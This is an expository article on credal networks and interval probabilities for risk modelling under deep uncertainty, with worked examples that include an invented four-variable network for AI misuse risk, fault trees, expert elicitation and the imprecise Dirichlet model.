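# Credal networks and interval probabilities in risk models under deep uncertainty

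## Bayesian networks in risk assessment and the problem of unknown numbers

A credal network is a probabilistic model for situations in which some of the probabilities are unknown. It extends the Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain events and the influences among them that assigns exact probabilities to every event. A credal network replaces some or all of these with sets of probabilities, often intervals such as 0.2 to 0.8, and produces lower and upper bounds on a risk. Engineers have used Bayesian networks since the 1990s to study how plants and control systems fail. Researchers now propose them for the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, a field with little data and much disagreement about the inputs. The bounds from a credal network might represent this ignorance more faithfully than a single figure does, or they might be too wide to act on.

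### A network with four variables

A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a collection of numbers. The graph has one node for each uncertain variable, and arrows connect the nodes so that no path of arrows leads back to its start. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a *parent* of the second. The numbers are stored in *conditional probability tables*, one per node. Each table lists the node's probabilities, with a row for every combination of its parents' values, so a node without parents has a single row.

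In a simple example, a developer is about to release an AI model that may have a dangerous capability (C), such as the ability to give real help with a serious cyberattack. An evaluation before release may flag that capability (E). Someone intent on misuse may get past the safeguards (B), and serious harm may follow (H). The network has arrows from C to E, from C to H and from B to H. All the figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic short and are not estimates for any real system.

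| Variable | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| C: the model has the dangerous capability | none | 0.3 |
| B: a misuser gets past the safeguards | none | 0.2 |
| E: the evaluation flags the capability | C | 0.8 if C is true; 0.1 if C is false |
| H: serious harm occurs | C and B | 0.1 if C and B are both true; 0.01 if only B is true; 0 if B is false |

The arrows missing from a Bayesian network also represent assumptions. Every Bayesian network satisfies the *Markov condition*, under which a node is independent of all other nodes except its descendants, given the values of its parents. B has no parents, and neither C nor E is its descendant, so B is independent of both. This means assuming that a more capable model gives a misuser no extra help in defeating the safeguards, and that a developer who sees a flag does not tighten the safeguards. Either assumption could be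 false. Mauá and Cozman (2020) point out in *Thirty years of credal networks* that an unreasonable independence assumption can be remedied by adding an arrow.

Because of the Markov condition, the tables together fix the *joint distribution*, the list of probabilities for every possible combination of values. Each entry is a product with one factor per node:

P(C, B, E, H) = P(C) × P(B) × P(E|C) × P(H|C, B)

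Here P(E|C) means the probability of E given C. In general, the joint probability is also a product, over all nodes, of the probability of each node's value given the values of its parents. The saving is modest for four yes-or-no variables, where eight table entries replace fifteen free probabilities, but it grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty such variables have more than a million joint probabilities, while a network in which no node has more than three parents needs at most 160 table entries.

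The probability of harm is the sum of the joint probabilities of all cases in which H is true. Harm requires a misuser who gets through, so only two routes contribute. E drops out of the sum because the probabilities of its two values add up to one on either route.

- Capable model, safeguards beaten: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006
- Model without the capability, safeguards beaten: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0014

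The total is P(H) = 0.0074, or about 1 in 135, and four-fifths of it comes through the capable model.

Suppose the evaluation raises a flag. The probability that the model has the capability and is flagged is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that it lacks the capability but is flagged anyway is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so P(E) = 0.31. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged model has the capability is P(C|E) = 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77. Replacing 0.3 with 0.77 raises the probability of harm, H, from 0.0074 to about 0.016 if the developer sees the flag and releases the model unchanged.

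### Shared causes and new evidence

Before Bayesian networks, safety engineers had a simpler tool, the fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back through AND and OR gates to the failures of single components. According to Portinale and Bobbio's *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (2013, first presented in 1999), its major weak point is that the analyst must treat those failures as statistically independent. Any fault tree converts directly into a Bayesian network, with each gate becoming a table that contains only zeros and ones. The network is more general because, as *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) explains, its tables can hold any conditional probabilities.

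Portinale and Bobbio modeled an industrial controller that processes a signal in three parallel channels, takes a majority vote, and has two power supplies. The redundant channels don't protect against a shared cause such as a failing power supply, which can send out too high a voltage and damage the processors in several channels at once. The network therefore has arrows from each supply to each processor. With Portinale and Bobbio's illustrative values, an over-voltage in one supply disables a given processor with probability 0.67, and an over-voltage in both does so with probability 0.89.

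The same controller, modelled without those arrows, shows how evidence changes the probabilities. After 400,000 hours of operation, the probability of a fault in any one processor is 0.175. If the engineers learn that the whole system has failed, it rises to 0.384. Evidence can also change which units are most likely to be faulty. Before the failure is known, the input units are slightly more likely to be faulty than the output units (0.106 against 0.093). Afterwards, the output units are more likely to be faulty (0.204 against 0.172), because the design has more redundancy on the input side. Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2011), in *Safety analysis in process facilities*, favoured Bayesian networks for gas plants for much the same reasons: the networks can represent dependence among events and update probabilities.

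The same features make Bayesian networks attractive for AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, observes that the later stages of a cyberattack depend on the success of earlier ones, and that a network can incorporate new results from benchmarks, red-team exercises and real incidents. But the inputs are poorer. The controller's tables rest on measurable failure rates, such as about 4.8 faults per ten million hours for a processor. For AI-enabled attacks, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that data are often unavailable and that experts frequently disagree about how severe the threats are. Even the available figures may be too high, since firms that sell security products have a reason to overstate the danger in their industry reports.

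### Two meanings of 0.5

The calculation in the four-variable example is the same even if the inputs are guesses. P(H) is 0.0074 whether the 0.2 probability of beating the safeguards comes from ten thousand recorded attempts or from a vote in a meeting. If the meeting had chosen 0.4, the probability of harm would have doubled to 0.0148. If it had set the evaluation's false-alarm rate at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the probability that a flag reflects a real capability would have dropped from 0.77 to 0.53. A reader who sees only the final figures cannot tell which inputs are well supported.

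A single probability can express either randomness in a process, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty, or a person's lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty. Evidence can reduce the lack of knowledge, but even someone who knows a fair coin well cannot predict the next toss. Suppose one analyst has tossed a coin ten thousand times, seen heads on half the tosses and found no pattern, and so gives heads a probability of 0.5. Another analyst also writes 0.5 for a bent metal disc that nobody has ever thrown, because she knows no reason to favour one side. Ten heads in a row would hardly change the first analyst's estimate and ought to change the second's a good deal, but the two reported probabilities do not show this difference.

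The reports leave out what John Maynard Keynes called the weight of an argument, which Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, explains as the quantity of relevant evidence in its premises. The tested coin has a great deal of weight behind its 0.5 and the disc has almost none. A related complaint is that exact probabilities can be spuriously precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of a forecast that the average surface temperature of the Earth will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If a probability of 0.75 seems about right, it is hard to say why 0.75001 or 0.7497 would be wrong, yet a model with exact inputs requires a choice among them.

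Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues from bets made at different times that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities, however unspecific their evidence. Someone who holds this view can still distinguish the coin from the disc, because new tosses would change the two probabilities very differently. That seems a fair answer for an analyst who will keep revising the estimate, but it is less useful to a regulator who reads 0.5 in a report without learning how easily new evidence would change it.

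### Deep uncertainty

Ignorance can also extend beyond a single coin or table entry. The DMDU Society, an association of specialists in decision making under deep uncertainty, uses "deep uncertainty" for cases where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences, what probabilities to give the inputs, or which consequences matter and how much. In risk modelling, the main difficulties are the model and its probabilities. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, place both among the uncertainties that analysts cannot treat probabilistically, and regard them as the more important ones. They quote the policy analyst Quade's earlier judgement that random variation is "among the least of our worries" by comparison.

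Experts in Uncertainty's *Deep Uncertainty* records that many analysts consider personal probabilities adequate for both randomness and ignorance, provided that the analyst also tests how much the answer changes when the inputs do. Others, often borrowing the language of Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), hold that in some situations nobody can define the probabilities at all. Catastrophic AI risk is plausibly one of these situations. In their account of the workshop, Jackson and colleagues describe both the structure of the scenarios and the values of key parameters as contested, which is almost word for word the definition of deep uncertainty.

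### Replacing numbers with sets

A credal network has the same graph as a Bayesian network, but each row of its probability tables holds a set of distributions, called a *credal set*, instead of a single distribution. Mauá and Cozman introduce the idea with a Cold War intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". When someone asked its writers what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20/80 to 80/20. A Bayesian network would need one figure from that range, but a credal network can directly use the statement that the probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The credal set contains every distribution consistent with that statement. The network's output is the lowest and highest probability of harm that its credal sets allow.

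The idea is almost as old as the Bayesian network, which appeared in the mid-1980s. Mauá and Cozman trace the earliest version with sets for parameters to Lamata and Moral, who published on upper and lower probabilities in dependence graphs in 1990. Cano, Delgado and Moral (1993), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Propagating Uncertainty in Directed Acyclic Networks*, then set out axioms for combining information across a network without specifying what form that information takes. The same rules therefore apply to exact probabilities, upper and lower probabilities, and the belief functions of Dempster-Shafer theory, a separate calculus of evidence. Researchers pursued the idea partly because a Bayesian network needs a great many probabilities, which experts find hard to supply. Another motive came from artificial intelligence, where researchers saw that one theory of imprecise probability could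 cover several competing languages for uncertainty, as Mauá and Cozman (2021) recall in *30 Years of Credal Networks*.

*Credal networks* (Cozman, 2000) introduced the general theory, attaching convex sets of probability distributions (sets that contain every mixture of their members) to directed acyclic graphs and giving methods for computing with them. Zaffalon suggested the name, and "credal set" is Levi's term, according to *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (Cozman, 2013), which also dates from 2000 but was put online later. Cozman's theory also showed that tables of sets are compatible with several different joint sets, depending on what the modeller takes independence to mean, whereas the exact tables of a Bayesian network determine exactly one joint distribution.

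Using credal sets in the tables does not correct a wrong graph. An analyst who doubts the 0.2 probability of beating the safeguards can replace it with an interval. But an analyst who suspects that a flag would lead the developer to strengthen those safeguards first has to add the missing arrow from E to B, and then find a credal set for each of the two rows that B's table now needs.

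## How ignorance about one parameter is written as a set of probabilities

In the four-variable network, a misuser got past the safeguards (B) with probability 0.2. Suppose the developer's engineers can say only that this probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Their credal set then contains every distribution that gives B a probability in this range. The smallest, 0.1, is the *lower probability* of B, and the largest, 0.4, is its *upper probability*.

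A yes-or-no variable needs only one interval, because the probability of "no" is one minus the probability of "yes". If the safeguards fail with probability between 0.1 and 0.4, they hold with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. For any event, the upper probability is one minus the lower probability of the opposite event. The engineers' set has two corners, or *extreme points*: the distributions that give B exactly 0.1 and exactly 0.4. Every other member is a mixture of these two. For example, the original 0.2 comes from mixing two parts of the first with one part of the second.

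Credal sets are usually convex, meaning that they contain every mixture of their members, and closed, meaning that they include their boundary. Convexity can add values that nobody believes. If the engineers know they have one of two filters, with failure rates of 0.1 and 0.4, a convex set also contains 0.25, although neither filter fails at that rate. Adding mixtures doesn't change the bounds, because a mixture never gives an event a probability outside the range of the distributions it combines.

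The largest possible set, called *vacuous*, contains every distribution, so the lower probability of B is 0 and the upper probability is 1.

### Variables with three values

A variable with more values needs an interval for each, and the intervals restrict one another because the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose that an attempt at misuse can end in three ways, and that an expert gives these (invented) ranges:

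| Outcome | Expert's interval | Interval after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Partial success | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Full success | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.1 |

The analyst should check that at least one distribution fits all three intervals. The lower bounds add up to 0.65 and the upper bounds to 1.2. Since 1 lies between these totals, such a distribution exists. If the expert had put "blocked" at 0.3 to 0.5, the upper bounds would have added up to only 0.9, and the credal set would have been empty.

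The analyst should also check that each end of each interval is attainable. Here "blocked" cannot have a probability of 0.5, because the other two outcomes together account for at most 0.4. The expert's statements therefore imply a lower end of 0.6 for "blocked". The other five ends are attainable.

The corrected set has four extreme points, in the order of the table: (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), (0.65, 0.3, 0.05), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Adding the ends of intervals is the wrong way to find the bounds on the probability of a combined event. The lower ends for partial and full success add to 0.15, but the probability of some success is at least 0.2, because the probability of a block is at most 0.8.

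### Prices or candidate models

Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), a standard work of the field, interprets the bounds as prices. For a ticket that pays $1 if the safeguards fail, the lower probability is the highest price at which a person will buy, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they will sell. The engineers would buy at 10 cents and sell at 40 cents, but at 25 cents they might do neither. Someone with an exact probability of 0.2 would accept one side of the bet at any price, buying below 20 cents and selling above it.

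On this reading, an expert who fails the consistency checks is making a bad trade. If the upper ends add up to 0.9, the expert will sell tickets on all three outcomes for a total of 90 cents and then pay out $1 whatever happens. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) lists avoiding such sure losses among the basic requirements of consistency, along with a stronger requirement called coherence. The expert in the table avoids a sure loss but is not coherent. Selling the tickets on partial and full success for 30 and 10 cents has the same result as buying the ticket on "blocked" for 60 cents, so an expert willing to make those sales has no reason to refuse to pay more than 50 cents for the "blocked" ticket.

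The other main reading treats the set as a list of exact models that the analyst cannot rule out, one of which may be correct. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) uses sets this way for sensitivity analysis, varying the uncertain inputs over their whole range and reporting the lowest and highest results. Levi, in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, warns against confusing an exact judgement measured imprecisely with a judgement that is itself indeterminate. Believers in exact probabilities can accept imprecise measurement but not indeterminate judgement.

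The arithmetic is the same on both readings, but they suit different parameters. The safeguards plausibly have some failure rate over many attempts, which the engineers could hope to discover. A particular AI model either has the dangerous capability or lacks it, so an interval of 0.2 to 0.5 for C describes a state of opinion, not a range containing a hidden frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a state to a committee in which each distribution is the opinion of one member.

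Jon Williamson objects to the betting interpretation because people may refuse every bet except at extremely favourable odds, in which case their refusals are weak evidence of what they believe. Mark Kaplan argues on the other side that a person who names 0.8 only because someone demanded a number has no real reason for choosing 0.8. For catastrophic risks, a betting ticket may also be worthless to its owner after the catastrophe it pays out on. The sensitivity reading avoids this last problem and is more natural for most risk models.

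### Intervals from expert judgement

The 1951 intelligence estimate on Yugoslavia shows how hard it can be to recover a probability from words. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that a few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds "serious possibility" stood for. Kent, a member of the board that had approved the text, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had understood something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board the same question, and their answers ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.

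Mauá and Cozman treat that range as the experts' joint statement, but Kent's account suggests that each board member had particular odds in mind and that the interval is the spread of their opinions, rather than a range any one of them had offered. The members did not know that they disagreed until Kent asked.

Kent and a colleague later drew up a table that gave each phrase a percentage and a margin. Written as intervals, its five grades are:

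| Phrase | Central value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| Probable | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Chances about even | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Probably not | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Almost certainly not | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

An earlier draft of Kent's scale of probability phrases had eleven grades, but Kent came to think they drew sharper distinctions than the evidence allowed. The final version has gaps, so no phrase covers a probability of 0.15. Kent also wanted to reserve the word "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. In the language of credal sets, "possible" is then nearly vacuous, because it rules out only probabilities of 0 and 1.

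Experts can often compare two probabilities more confidently than they can state either. Mauá and Cozman mention constraints that tie one probability to twice another. Suppose the expert on misuse says only that partial success is at least twice as likely as full success. The extreme points of the resulting set are certain blocking, certain partial success, and a distribution with 2/3 on partial and 1/3 on full success. Full success therefore has an upper probability of 1/3, while the intervals for the other two outcomes run from 0 to 1. These three intervals don't preserve the expert's judgement, because they allow partial and full success to have a probability of 0.3 each, which the expert has ruled out. An analyst should therefore keep the comparison as a constraint on the set. If the comparison links two rows of a table (harm is twice as likely with the capability as without it), the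 rows are no longer *separately specified*, because a choice in one limits the choice in the other.

When several experts disagree, the analyst can average their figures or keep the whole range. Averaging can create a belief that none of them holds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, two experts agree that two events are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The average probability is 1/2 for each event and 5/18 for both happening. Independence would require 1/4, so the averaged probabilities make the events dependent.

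Keeping the range avoids this for a single parameter, but it gives the most extreme expert a great deal of influence. Adding another expert can widen the range but never narrow it. A wide interval can result from scarce evidence, but also from two equally reliable witnesses who flatly contradict each other. The Encyclopedia therefore rejects interval width as a general measure of the weight of evidence.

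### Intervals from counts

Suppose a system fails in n of N trials. The observed frequency n/N is a natural estimate of the chance of failure, but if there have been no failures, it is 0 whether N is one or a million.

A Bayesian analyst avoids this by starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the unknown chance, which the data then modify. For a yes-or-no variable the convenient priors are beta distributions, the two-valued case of a family called Dirichlet distributions. Each has two settings: t is the probability of failure that the analyst expects before any trials, and s is the strength of that expectation, measured in trials. After the data, the probability that the next trial fails is

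(n + st) / (N + s)

The formula gives the failure frequency the analyst would have seen with s extra trials, of which a share t were failures. It requires a value for t, but an analyst with no prior knowledge of the parameter has no basis for choosing one.

The *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which Walley set out in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), keeps s fixed and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. If t approaches 0, the s extra trials were all successes. If it approaches 1, they were all failures. The probability of failure on the next trial therefore lies in the interval

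n / (N + s) to (n + s) / (N + s)

The interval's width is s/(N + s). With no data, it runs from 0 to 1, and after s trials it is half as wide. With more data, both ends approach the observed frequency.

Suppose that testers attack the safeguards 1,000 times and never get through. With s = 2, the lower probability of a breach on the next attempt is 0 and the upper probability is 2/1,002, or about 0.002. Lowering the upper probability to 1 in 10,000 would take almost 20,000 attempts without a breach. The lower probability stays at 0 until a breach occurs. The calculation assumes that every attempt, including the next one, has the same unknown chance of success. If real misusers are more skilled than the hired testers, 0.002 may be far too low.

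An advantage of the imprecise Dirichlet model is that the interval it gives for an event does not depend on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. Walley's example is a bag of coloured marbles from which six draws have produced one red. A uniform prior gives the next marble a probability of 0.25 of being red if the categories are "red" and "other", but 0.2 if the categories are four colours. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives an interval of 0.125 to 0.375 in both cases.

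The choice of s is a compromise, because a large s gives cautious intervals that shrink slowly, while a small s lets a few observations change the interval a lot. Bernard's guideline is that the interval should be wide enough to include the results from the standard "ignorant" priors. For a yes-or-no variable, these priors have strengths between 0 and 2, so s = 2 covers them all. With s = 1, the interval for the next observation matches the limits from conventional, non-Bayesian statistics. Bernard recommends 1 or 2 but considers the question unsettled, especially for variables with many values. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper end of the interval is about 0.001 with s = 1 and 0.002 with s = 2.

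### Where the model fails

Troffaes and colleagues found s = 2 a poor choice for failures that strike several components at once. Their example has four redundant components and a record of 36 failures, of which 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. Before seeing the record, the analyst believed at most 0.015 of failures would involve three components. With s = 2, the record lowers the upper probability of such a failure from 0.015 to less than 0.0008. This drop is far too large, because even if the true share were 0.015, a record of 36 failures would contain no such failure more than half the time.

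Adding the analyst's prior bound to the model causes the problem. With t free to range from 0 to 1, the upper end would be 2/38, or about 0.05. But analysts often have prior information and want to use it. Troffaes and colleagues propose an interval for s as well, and a way to elicit it. The upper value of s is the number of single-component failures that would lead the analyst to halve the upper probability of a multiple failure. The lower value is the number of multiple failures that would lead the analyst to halve the lower probability of a single-component failure. Taking 10 and 1 as reasonable answers, they obtain an upper probability of about 0.003 for a triple failure. A range for s also widens the resulting interval when the data contradict the analyst's prior bounds.

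A more damaging criticism is that the imprecise Dirichlet model can fail to learn anything when observations may be wrong. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) consider a medical test that can give false positives and false negatives. They prove that if both errors have any positive probability, however small, the model's probability that the next patient is ill still runs from 0 to 1 after any number of test results.

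The cause is the extreme priors in the set. Some of them put almost all their weight on the disease being practically non-existent. One confirmed case would refute these, but a positive result from a fallible test does not, because it could be a false alarm. Negative results likewise fail to refute the priors at the other extreme. Analysts are used to ignoring a tiny error rate because it makes only a tiny difference with a single ordinary prior, but with this set it determines whether test results can refute the extreme priors.

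This matters for AI evaluations because they are fallible tests. The evaluation in the four-variable example makes both kinds of error, so a laboratory that applied it to a thousand AI models, starting from the imprecise Dirichlet model, would still have a vacuous interval for the next one. Starting from complete ignorance would be no better, since Walley showed that a vacuous set of priors stays vacuous whatever the data. Piatti and colleagues conclude that analysts should look for weak starting assumptions that are still stronger than the near-ignorance of the imprecise Dirichlet model. In practice, analysts would have to exclude the most extreme priors and justify doing so. *Learning from multinomial data*, by Coolen and Augustin, offers a different method for counts, which gives lower and upper probabilities for the next observation without assuming how many categories are possible.

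### Intervals around a doubtful estimate

Sometimes the analyst has an exact estimate p from a published study or an earlier model and does not entirely trust it. The *contamination model* gives the estimate a weight of 1 − e and leaves the remaining weight, e, to a completely unknown distribution. That distribution may give the event any probability from 0 to 1, so the event's probability lies in the interval

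(1 − e)p to (1 − e)p + e

If the estimate is p = 0.2 and the analyst's distrust of it is e = 0.1, the interval runs from 0.18 to 0.28. Its width is e whatever the estimate, so it can be very wide relative to the probability of a rare event. If p is 0.001, the same e gives an interval from 0.0009 to 0.1009. The upper end is about a hundred times the estimate and depends almost entirely on e.

The imprecise Dirichlet model provides a scale for the distrust e, which can otherwise be hard to interpret. The model's interval equals the one the contamination formula gives for the observed frequency n/N when e = s/(N + s). With s = 2, an analyst who contaminates an estimate by 0.1 therefore trusts it as much as a frequency observed in 18 trials. That is too little trust for an estimate based on thousands of relevant cases, and it may be too much for one expert's guess about an unprecedented event.

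### The exactness of the endpoints

An interval that starts at exactly 0.1 seems as hard to justify as the choice of 0.2 over 0.21 for the probability of a breach. An analyst who is unsure of the endpoints could use a set of intervals, then a set of those sets, and so on. Williamson argues that the analyst should get off this "uncertainty escalator" at a single exact probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia treats how many levels of uncertainty to model as a practical choice. A model of the tides has to include the Moon but can leave out Venus, and a model of severe uncertainty may likewise need sets of probabilities but not sets of sets. Another option is a second-order distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of a probability, though averaging over it gives a single number again. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, prefers a model of vague belief that combines exact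 and imprecise probabilities, with a best guess inside the interval.

Walley's interpretation suggests a better reply, because he regarded most such models as incomplete descriptions of a person's opinions. Engineers who state a lower probability of 0.1 commit themselves to buying the ticket at 10 cents, but they need not have decided what they would do at 11. The lower endpoint only has to be low enough to be safe. If they hesitate between 0.1 and 0.12, they can write 0.1 and lose a little information, whereas a single estimate cannot be rounded safely in either direction.

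The choice of endpoints still affects the result. In the four-variable network, moving the upper endpoint for a breach from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the upper probability of serious harm from 0.0148 to 0.0185. Engineers who cannot decide between the two values should use 0.5 or report both results.

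## How local intervals combine into bounds on the risk

The analyst of the four-variable network chose an exact figure for every table entry. Suppose she can now defend only ranges for six of them (these numbers are also invented). The model has the dangerous capability (C) with probability 0.1 to 0.6, and a misuser gets past the safeguards (B) with probability 0.05 to 0.5. The evaluation flags (E) a capable model with probability 0.6 to 0.9, and a model without the capability with probability 0.05 to 0.2. If a misuser gets through, the probability of serious harm (H) is 0.02 to 0.3 if the model is capable and 0.001 to 0.02 if it is not. The only entry that stays exact is the probability of harm if the safeguards hold, which is 0.

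Picking one value from each interval produces an ordinary Bayesian network. *Strategy Selection in Influence Diagrams using Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) treats a credal network as a set of Bayesian networks that share a graph and differ in their parameters. The bounds on the risk are the lowest and highest risks computed from these networks.

### The strong extension

Each choice of probabilities within the local ranges yields a joint distribution, which is the product of one factor per node. Mauá and Cozman call the set of all these joint distributions the *complete extension* of the credal network. Adding every mixture of its members produces the *strong extension*, which most work on credal networks uses. It is the largest set that respects both the ranges and the independences in the graph, so it adds no further assumptions.

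The mixing step can make independent events dependent. Suppose B and C are independent in two distributions, one with P(C) = 0.1 and P(B) = 0.05, the other with P(C) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.5. In an equal mixture of the two, C has probability 0.35, B has probability 0.275, and both are true with probability 0.1525. Independence would require about 0.096. The strong extension therefore contains distributions in which B and C are dependent.

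De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, prefers the complete extension for this reason. It has a clear meaning, which is that one Bayesian network is right and the analyst does not know which. De Bock says he does not understand why most authors choose the strong extension instead. Cozman defends that choice using the betting interpretation, under which two people with the same buying and selling prices for every gamble have equivalent beliefs, so a theory should not distinguish a set from the same set with its mixtures added. The dispute rarely affects a risk estimate, because adding mixtures leaves the bounds on an event's probability unchanged. It would matter for bounds on the correlation between B and C, which is zero throughout the complete extension but not throughout the strong one.

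### Why a corner gives each bound

The analyst needs to check only 64 of the infinitely many Bayesian networks that the six intervals allow. Mauá and Cozman prove that if each table row has its own closed, convex credal set with finitely many extreme points, each exact bound occurs at some combination of extreme points, one from each set. Here the extreme points are the two ends of each interval, so there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations.

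The formula for the risk shows why this works:

P(H) = P(B) × [P(C) × P(H|C, B) + (1 − P(C)) × P(H|not C, B)]

If five of the six inputs stay fixed, P(H) changes linearly with the sixth, so it reaches its maximum at one end of that input's interval. An analyst can therefore start from any network in the set and move each input in turn to whichever end gives the higher risk, without ever lowering P(H). After at most six moves, every input is at an end of its interval. The upper bound on the risk is therefore reached at some combination of endpoints, and the same reasoning applies to the lower bound.

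A probability that takes account of evidence, such as P(C|E), is a ratio of two sums of this kind. If the evidence has positive probability, the ratio either rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant as one input increases, so its extremes are also at the ends of that input's interval. For variables with more than two values, the corners, or extreme points, of the credal set replace the ends. For example, the misuse attempt with three possible outcomes had four extreme points to try.

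Each bound therefore comes from one ordinary Bayesian network, whose tables the analyst can print. A regulator who finds an upper bound alarming can read the assumptions behind it and dispute them one at a time. The drawback is that even a small network can have a huge number of corners. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (da Rocha and Cozman, 2013) describes a network of four three-valued variables, one of them a child of the other three, with three extreme points in each row. This network has 3³⁰ corners, about 200 trillion, so larger networks need the methods described in the next section.

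### The bounds in the four-variable network

A computer can try all 64 corners, but here the formulas show directly which ones matter. A dash means the input has no effect on the answer.

| Input | Range | Lowest P(H) | Highest P(H) | Lowest P(C) after a flag | Highest P(C) after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | – | – |
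| E, if C is true | 0.6 to 0.9 | – | – | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| E, if C is false | 0.05 to 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| H, if C and B are true | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.3 | – | – |
| H, if only B is true | 0.001 to 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 | – | – |
| **Answer** | | **0.000145** | **0.094** | **0.25** | **0.96** |

The lower bound on harm is 0.05 × (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.000145, or about 1 in 6,900. The upper bound is 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.02) = 0.094, or about 1 in 11. The earlier exact answer of 0.0074 lies between them, but the upper bound is almost 650 times the lower one.

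The probability that a flagged model has the capability is at least 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18) = 0.25 and at most 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.02), or about 0.96. The upper bound uses the evaluation's highest detection rate and lowest false-alarm rate, which make a flag the strongest evidence of the capability. The lower bound uses the opposite end of each interval.

If the evaluation raises no flag, these two corners give the opposite bounds. The highest probability that an unflagged model has the capability, about 0.43, comes from an evaluation that catches only 60% of capable models and falsely flags 20% of the others. The lowest, about 0.012, comes from the more accurate evaluation. An analyst therefore cannot choose one pessimistic setting for the evaluation and use it for every question.

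Fault trees are simpler, because making a component less reliable can never make the system safer. *Imprecise Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Antonucci, de Campos and Corani, 2010) gives the example of a brake that fails if its pads fail, or if its sensor, controller and actuator all fail. The sensor has certainly failed, the controller and actuator have each failed with probability 0.8 to 1, and the pads have failed with probability 0 to 0.2. Setting every probability to its lowest value gives a lower bound of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on the probability that the brake fails, and setting every probability to its highest value gives an upper bound of 1. If the intervals for the controller and actuator start at 0.7 instead, the lower bound drops to 0.49, and the bounds no longer show whether the brake is more likely than not to fail.

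### What free mixing discards

Trying every combination of interval endpoints assumes that the network is separately specified, so that a value in one table row puts no limit on the value in another. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) defends this assumption as the natural way to express imprecision. It also suits how analysts collect numbers, usually by asking about one row at a time. But it discards any information about which values in different rows occur together.

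Two experts on misuse can illustrate the loss. To keep the arithmetic short, each gives a single probability of harm after a breach, whatever the model's capability. Expert 1 thinks the safeguards stop almost everyone but the few who get through are skilled and dangerous, so P(B) = 0.05 and P(H|B) = 0.3. Expert 2 thinks the safeguards are weak but most people who beat them are amateurs, so P(B) = 0.5 and P(H|B) = 0.02. They disagree by a factor of ten about the probability of a breach and a factor of fifteen about the probability of harm after one, but they almost agree about the risk, which is 0.015 for Expert 1 and 0.010 for Expert 2.

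An analyst who turns the two experts' answers into a separate interval for each probability loses this agreement. Multiplying the lower ends gives 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, and multiplying the upper ends gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The upper bound is ten times the higher of the experts' own answers, and it assumes weak safeguards that still let through mainly dangerous people, which neither expert believes. The running example may have the same flaw. Its upper bound of 0.094 combines a breach probability of 0.5 with a harm probability of 0.3 for capable models, and if those figures came from people who reason like these two experts, none of them believes both figures.

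Missing data can link inputs in the same way. Antonucci (2008), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Graphical Models*, considers four records of three variables A, B and C (not those of the running example) in a network with arrows from A to B and from B to C. One record lacks the value of B. If B was true in that record, the observed frequencies are P(B|A) = 1 and P(C|B) = 2/3. If B was false, they are P(B|A) = 2/3 and P(C|B) = 1/2. A separately specified network also allows P(B|A) = 1 with P(C|B) = 1/2, although neither value of B produces that pair.

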